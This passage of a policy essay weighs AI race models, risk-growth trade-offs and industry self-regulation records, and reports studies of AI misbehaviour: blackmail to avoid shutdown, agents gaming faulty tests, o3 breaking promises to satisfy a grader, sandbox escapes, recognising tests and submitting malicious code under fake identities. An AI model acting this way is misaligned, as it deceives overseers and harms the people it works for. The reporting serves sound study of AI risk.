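| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make things worse here, as one might expect, but more surprisingly, so does information. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading team knows it is 0.3 ahead of the second. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3, so that the second team could not overtake it even by abandoning safety. A close race is therefore very dangerous when the teams know it is close.

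However, extra teams can reduce the risk slightly if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. They make it more likely that the winner is a strong team, which has less need to cut corners.

The bleak results assume that there is only one prize, that any added safety slows a team down, that teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, and that customers do not care about safety. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, safety wins business. Frontier AI seems to be somewhere in between, because customers pay for reliability but do not see how well a company contains its tests. The market has also had room for several companies so far, and coming second still earns billions of dollars. The single-prize assumption would fit better if one company's AI began improving itself and left the others behind.

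If the model is roughly right, mergers should make AI safer. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a newer working paper with a similar conclusion. Dziuda, a co-author, recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. The paper also finds merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed. Andreessen and LeCun would both object that this gives a few organisations control of AI. Armstrong and his colleagues' model leaves out that concern, since its only bad outcomes are a disaster and a rival's success.

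People also seem to behave recklessly in races for reasons the 2013 model leaves out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but the player's own risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk all drove unsafe choices. The results may not apply to chief executives, but executives say similar things about their rivals.

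### When rivals can see each other slow down

Real companies make a series of decisions and watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they stop at a definite point. The first to stop knows that its rival will see this and no longer have a reason to continue.

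Both firms may race until disaster strikes if each is slow enough to detect that the other has stopped, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

The two findings do not contradict each other, because the models make different assumptions. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, teams learn how close a rival is and can respond only by cutting corners on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn that a rival has stopped, which makes it safer for them to stop too.

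In September 2026, after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published a model in which firms can also pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible whenever the best AI is ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the risk of disaster per unit of time while the firms race:

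- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cut-offs, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring this about alone.

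This is the best theoretical support for self-regulation of catastrophic risks, since two selfish companies can restrain themselves without government. But they do so only when the danger to their own profits is large enough. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. A risk could easily be small relative to a company's growth but far too large for everybody else, and the companies would then race.

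The threat of being sued after a disaster would do little more to deter AI companies, because they would already have lost everything in the disaster. A compulsory insurance premium that rose with the danger would make racing more expensive from the start.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh found that a long enough delay in noticing prevents cooperation in the middle range of risk, where it would otherwise be possible. The independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could help even without the power to punish anyone, provided they told the other companies what they saw. The hard part would be including every serious competitor, in China as well as America.

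### How much risk is growth worth?

Andreessen's claim that delaying AI kills people leaves open how much danger would be worth accepting to avoid the delay. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tried to work this out. Society either uses an AI that greatly speeds up economic growth, with some chance that it kills everyone, or does without it. The answer depends on how much better life gets as people get richer, which Jones describes with a standard formula:

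u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here u is a person's wellbeing, c is their consumption, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which is assigned a wellbeing of zero. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c.

Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, which is about right for the United States. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, the formula for wellbeing becomes 7 − 1/c. Wellbeing is then 6 today and would be 7 with infinite wealth. So AI could make people's lives at most a sixth better by making them richer, and it would be foolish to risk much for that. When γ is 1, there is no such ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing.

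In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. With γ at 1, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of killing everybody. With γ at 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the best policy is not to start, even with γ at 1.

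A second version has a single risk at the start and allows AI to extend life. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the limit on how much wealth can improve wellbeing does not apply to them. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that society discounts the future by another 1%, after allowing for births. The future is then worth about 1/0.02, or 50, times a year's wellbeing. If AI halves the death rate, the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67, times a year's wellbeing. A 25% chance of losing all of it reduces the expected value from 67 to 50, so about 25% is the largest risk worth taking,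 before counting any extra wealth.

Caring more about future generations can either raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives. If AI doubles lifespans, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. This complicates the argument of effective altruists who favour caution for the sake of future people.

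Jones therefore supports Andreessen up to a point. If AI would cure most diseases, even a substantial risk of extinction could be worth taking, provided the only alternative was never building it. But most people who want to slow AI down are asking for a delay, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced.

His numbers also allow a rough estimate of the harm from waiting. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a year's delay means that an extra 0.5% of the population die. The delay still saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point, say from 5% to 4.4%. This estimate ignores the lost economic growth and the people who might live in the future. Like Jones's analysis, it also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many people would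 consider extinction much worse.

In Jones's model, when γ is 1 or more, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as people get richer. A billionaire investor like Andreessen should therefore be less willing to take the gamble than a poor farmer.

### When slow adoption is best

Jones's society makes one decision about AI, whereas the society in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) can adopt it one industry at a time and learn about the danger as it goes. Each year without a disaster is a sign that there may never be one. AI makes each industry more productive and speeds up growth, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back.

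An industry should adopt AI once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of disaster that year, times the chance that the industry gets stuck with AI, times the damage and lost output that would follow. In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the risk in the first year is about 1%. After 20 quiet years, the estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8%.

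Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that half the industries using AI would be unable to stop using it and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, it is best to take about 40 years to adopt AI everywhere if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster progress makes slower adoption better because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because larger future gains make a short delay matter less.

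In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and damages democracy. A tax on each industry equal to the harm it ignores would solve the problem, but a government would need to know a great deal to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman's simpler alternative is to let low-risk industries adopt AI freely and make high-risk ones wait. This regulates applications, much as LeCun wants, and leaves research alone because only the use of AI causes harm in the model.

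The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the assumption that the damage would exceed everything the industry produces. If the damage would be smaller, gradual adoption is still best, but faster progress becomes a reason to speed up adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how much it uses AI. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If people discover harms by using AI, faster adoption generally reveals problems sooner, and the case for fast adoption is stronger still if society can reverse course.

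Each assumption seems right for some dangers. Few people predicted every way a chatbot could mislead its users, but learning from use works poorly when a disaster leaves no chance to correct it. Learning from use also requires companies to report what went wrong, which they may avoid if they expect to be sued. Gans's argument for speed therefore works best alongside a duty to report accidents.

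## Experiments and incidents that bear on the danger

Economists who model the gamble on AI have to assume some chance of disaster because they cannot measure it. Andreessen puts the chance at about zero and calls the fear a "category error", while LeCun says that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did what OpenAI had asked of them. Researchers can test part of this, because models that only do what people tell them to do should not break clearly stated rules.

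### Do models break explicit rules?

In 2025 Anthropic studied what it called agentic misalignment by putting models from many developers into invented ethical dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, an AI monitored email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to shut the AI down, and his emails showed that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, according to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026).

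Nobody had asked the model to blackmail anyone, but the setting was very artificial. The designers gave the model both a threat and a secret it could use to counter that threat, and the two would seldom appear in the same inbox in a real office.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

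Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each other's work. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw one in the record still cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% where honest agents stayed silent.

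All of these experiments used programming problems, most used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. When cheating started without a plant, the instructions had forbidden it but also said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. A human employee might have been unsure which instruction to follow. The cheating also did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

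Even so, most agents in some of these teams did what their instructions forbade. A company that runs safety tests on a model alone could see a cheating rate of 7% and miss how the same model behaves in a team.

### Where unintended aims come from

Anthropic's researchers have since attributed the blackmail to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats and included hardly any examples of a model using tools to act on its own (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from the text it first trained on, so it treats its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

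This slightly supports Andreessen's argument, because a model can act out science fiction without fearing death. But a model with access to a real inbox would send a real threat, whatever role it was playing.

Training can also teach a model the wrong aim. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scores well. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that aims for a high score behaves like one that aims to do what its developers want.

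Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

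The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what it had learned the grader rewards. The researchers had not made it dishonest, because it had broken its promise at about the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents.

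The pattern also appeared with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over training, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders. Its choices changed much less when the documents set users against leaders and left the grader out, so it is unlikely that the later versions were simply more suggestible.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the researchers had to implant the beliefs they wanted to study. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the o3 that customers used may have behaved better.

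Nobody has shown that a model wants anything, so Andreessen's "category error" argument has not been refuted as a claim about models' inner lives. But it is wrong about their behaviour, because models pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend, even against clear instructions.

LeCun's version is harder to dismiss. People chose the grader and wrote the faulty tests, so in a sense the models did what they were trained to do, though not what their developers intended. The o3 result also fits LeCun's complaint that language models have no separate objective for an engineer to set.

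### How much the models have improved

Newer models do much better on several of these tests. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0% on the blackmail scenario, as ice-ice-bear notes. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a cheat that the system had accepted, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Anthropic has also run more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox:

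| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is good evidence for defenders of self-regulation. No law required Anthropic to lower these rates, and it lowered them in months.

Some training methods reduce misbehaviour much more than others, though. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its values. A much smaller set of chats, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked equally well.

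The advice chats also improved the model's results on a broader audit, whereas training on imitations of the test did little for its behaviour elsewhere. A company that wanted only a good score could therefore get one without making its model much safer. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the imitations, and outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it.

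Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. Some of its improvement might therefore come from recognising tests. That would matter, since the o3 experiment shows that a model can be honest mainly because it expects honesty to score well. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's view that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK government's AI Security Institute and two other outside organisations tested the underlying model before its release. Their testing is a useful check on Anthropic, but a model that recognises Anthropic's tests may also recognise theirs.

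### Misbehaviour beyond artificial settings

Like the Hugging Face break-in, another test in 2026 had effects outside the test environment. In July, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code to GitHub, a public platform where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

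ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, summarised an incident report from the institute that appears to concern the same test. The testers had not restricted the agents' access to the open internet, and the institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. LeCun could fairly say that this incident was preventable too, but keeping agents off the internet is not a general solution, because many customers want them for their ability to use it.

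Outside deliberate tests, serious misbehaviour seems to be rare. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 responses it monitored, and these were attempts to complete the user's task, with no sign of a separate goal. It found no openly malicious actions or long-running deception, but found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. If a model gave 100 million responses a day, a rate of 0.01% would still mean 10,000 responses with unwanted actions, and the harm would depend on what the model had access to.

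### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Using AI to break into computers is a different problem from misalignment, because the criminals who do it want the AI to follow their instructions. Andreessen accepts that the danger of such misuse is real, while LeCun thinks people greatly overstate it.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had combined software that security teams built to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The security firm Infrawatch found such software running on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that one gang told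 a victim who wanted to pay that it was too busy and would get back in touch.

The NCSC's findings support LeCun in one important way, because they roughly fit his comparison with email spam. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

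Many organisations have neglected prevention for years, and preventable attacks still do damage as a result. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. AI makes it much riskier for a company to leave an old weakness unrepaired and hope that nobody finds it, and the company's customers bear some of the loss if someone does.

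Andreessen's answer is to use AI for defence, and the NCSC agrees that this will eventually be the best approach. But Martin reports that one of the NCSC's chief technologists expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. Defenders do have some successes. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes how companies and governments hurried to install updates in late October after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on.

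The November findings also describe what attackers had done so far with the models they could get. In December the AI Security Institute published results from its hardest simulated company network, which had strong defences and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulation was not a perfect copy of a real company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes an NCSC official who cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

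Sceptics have reason to distrust AI companies' claims about their own models. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* (April 2026) that Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 checked by hand. The December result came from the British government, which isn't selling a model, so this objection does not apply to it.

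The December result also weakens the case for releasing every model openly. If open models stay only some months behind closed ones, attackers could download something as capable as GPT-6 Astra within about a year. Organisations that take the NCSC's advice would then have about a year to fix the weaknesses they have tolerated.

### How far this is from extinction

None of these experiments or incidents shows that AI will kill everybody, or that it could. To take over the world, an AI would have to hold on to a harmful aim for a long time and defeat every attempt to stop it, which is far more than it needs to do to blackmail a fictional executive or cheat on a faulty test. Most of this misbehaviour was an attempt to finish a task, and it often stopped when the training, instructions or task changed.

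The evidence does not rule out extinction either. The o3 researchers studied short tasks, which they say are quite unlike the long projects in which misalignment would do the most harm. Tests also become less informative as models get better at recognising them, so good results from future models will be less reassuring than the same results would have been in 2025.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of about thirty governments, is the nearest thing to a joint expert view. In the February 2026 edition, its experts judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, but that those abilities were improving. They disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. Their judgement came before the summer's incidents and the December hacking results, which are evidence of better abilities but little evidence of whether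 a model would ever use them to seize control.

These studies are a reason to raise Andreessen's estimate of about zero, though the improvement from training also gives people who were certain of disaster some reason for comfort. No experiment so far can show whether the risk of extinction is closer to 1% or 10%, and in some versions of Jones's model, a 1% risk is worth taking but a 10% risk is not.

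## The record of self-regulation in other industries

Nobody can yet measure how dangerous frontier AI is, but other industries provide plenty of evidence about how well companies police themselves. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers, aircraft makers and biologists have all written some of their own safety rules. These rules worked mostly where a public authority could step in if the industry failed, an arrangement closer to co-regulation than pure self-regulation.

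### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

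The codes set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but gave no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

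King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American law requires. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. After joining, they reduced their emissions no faster than non-members. Some estimates showed members improving more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report a large improvement that it would probably have made anyway.

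This kind of comparison can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that find pollution hardest to cut are the ones that join, an effective programme will appear not to work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining as a whole. If officials in New Jersey put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in the state, Dow might join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

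They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so joining offset nearly four years of reductions. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no effect on pollution per employee in most of its estimates and an increase of 7 to 9% in a few. Their method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not spread to the company's other plants. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

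King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could make pollution worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Membership can make good and bad companies look alike, so campaigners and officials stop pressuring the bad ones.

Responsible Care did much better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would have saved $180 million a year. The programme seems to have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

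Critics said the failure on pollution was partly due to a lack of outside checks. In 2002 the association told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 it required every member to get certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

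A likely reason is that the auditors certify a system for managing pollution, and a company can have a good system and still emit as much as before. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 facilities under outside audit and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Those figures cover only members, so they do not show whether membership caused the fall.

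### Nuclear power

American nuclear power is a better example for defenders of self-regulation. Before 1979 many utility managers saw a nuclear plant as just another power station and cared mainly about its output, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict public standards and said the industry must also police itself. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

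The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO was then inspecting 66 sites, each every two years. A team of about 20 people prepared for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities for that visit only.

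INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, a grade one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

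*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, gives the best-known account of why executives took this so seriously. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so every utility depended on the worst-run plant in the country. Three Mile Island had already stopped the industry from expanding. A chief executive who heard a bad grade in that private room therefore had 25 colleagues with a strong interest in fixing the problem, and they often lent staff to help.

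Insurance added a financial incentive. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual insurer, which charges less for sites with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI. However, the nuclear policies cover damage to the utility's own site, and a federal law limits what the utility would owe to the public.

INPO was also backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping during their shifts. INPO sent letters and held meetings for more than two years without getting the changes it wanted. The NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns,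 then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed at Peach Bottom, but it worked better everywhere else once executives had seen what happened there.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety INPO caused. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, but almost every utility joined at the same time, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. Government oversight was also intense. In a 2011 report for a federal commission on nuclear waste, StoneTurn found that most plants had the equivalent of three or more full-time NRC inspectors. The agency responsible for ordinary workplace safety had about one inspector for every 4,000 workplaces.

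Some critics think INPO weakened that oversight. According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted government inspection of how utilities managed their plants, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO instead. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. INPO and the NRC also both failed for years to notice acid eating through the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had left only a thin inner lining.

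The oil commission recommended a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but said it must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Oil executives admitted to the commission that the API's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government had copied many of these standards into law. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

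### Finance

US law requires stockbrokers to regulate themselves. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body formed in 2007, and nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join it. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, tests brokers, and can fine them or ban them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects it, and can overturn its penalties. FINRA is therefore a form of co-regulation. In 2026 it became the model for a proposed AI body.

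FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a mixed record. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had failed to police the dealers and that they had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. FINRA also failed to stop Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion, although at least five sources had given credible warnings between 2003 and 2005.

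Bernard Madoff's much larger fraud shows the risk of relying too heavily on the public regulator. Madoff had held senior posts in the industry's self-regulatory body, and FINRA argued that it had no authority over the part of his business where the fraud took place. But the SEC did have that authority, and it missed the fraud despite repeated complaints.

In 2004 the SEC also tried a looser arrangement, letting the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

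### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on aircraft makers' own engineers to do part of its safety checking, because it cannot employ enough experts itself. In 2011 the oil commission praised this as a good way to share experts. Commercial aviation had become safer, with major accidents falling from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even as the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

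Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had been hurrying to match a new Airbus and wanted airlines to be able to use the MAX without retraining pilots in simulators. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this, and they let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did safety checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve these employees individually.

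Boeing had strong reasons to avoid the 737 MAX crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion. Its reputation and its customers' lives depended on the plane, but it still took the risk. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument from incentives, because a company in a hurry can misjudge its own interests.

Organizations can check themselves more successfully if their safety reviewers do not answer to the managers responsible for deadlines. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another authority enforces the safety rules. According to the oil commission, the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since.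 An AI company could copy this structure, though the Navy has no shareholders and does not compete with rivals to release products first.

### Biology

Biologists acted before anyone had been hurt. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met for the Asilomar conference, which Ng cited to LeCun. They agreed that the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated danger of each experiment, and they ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines.

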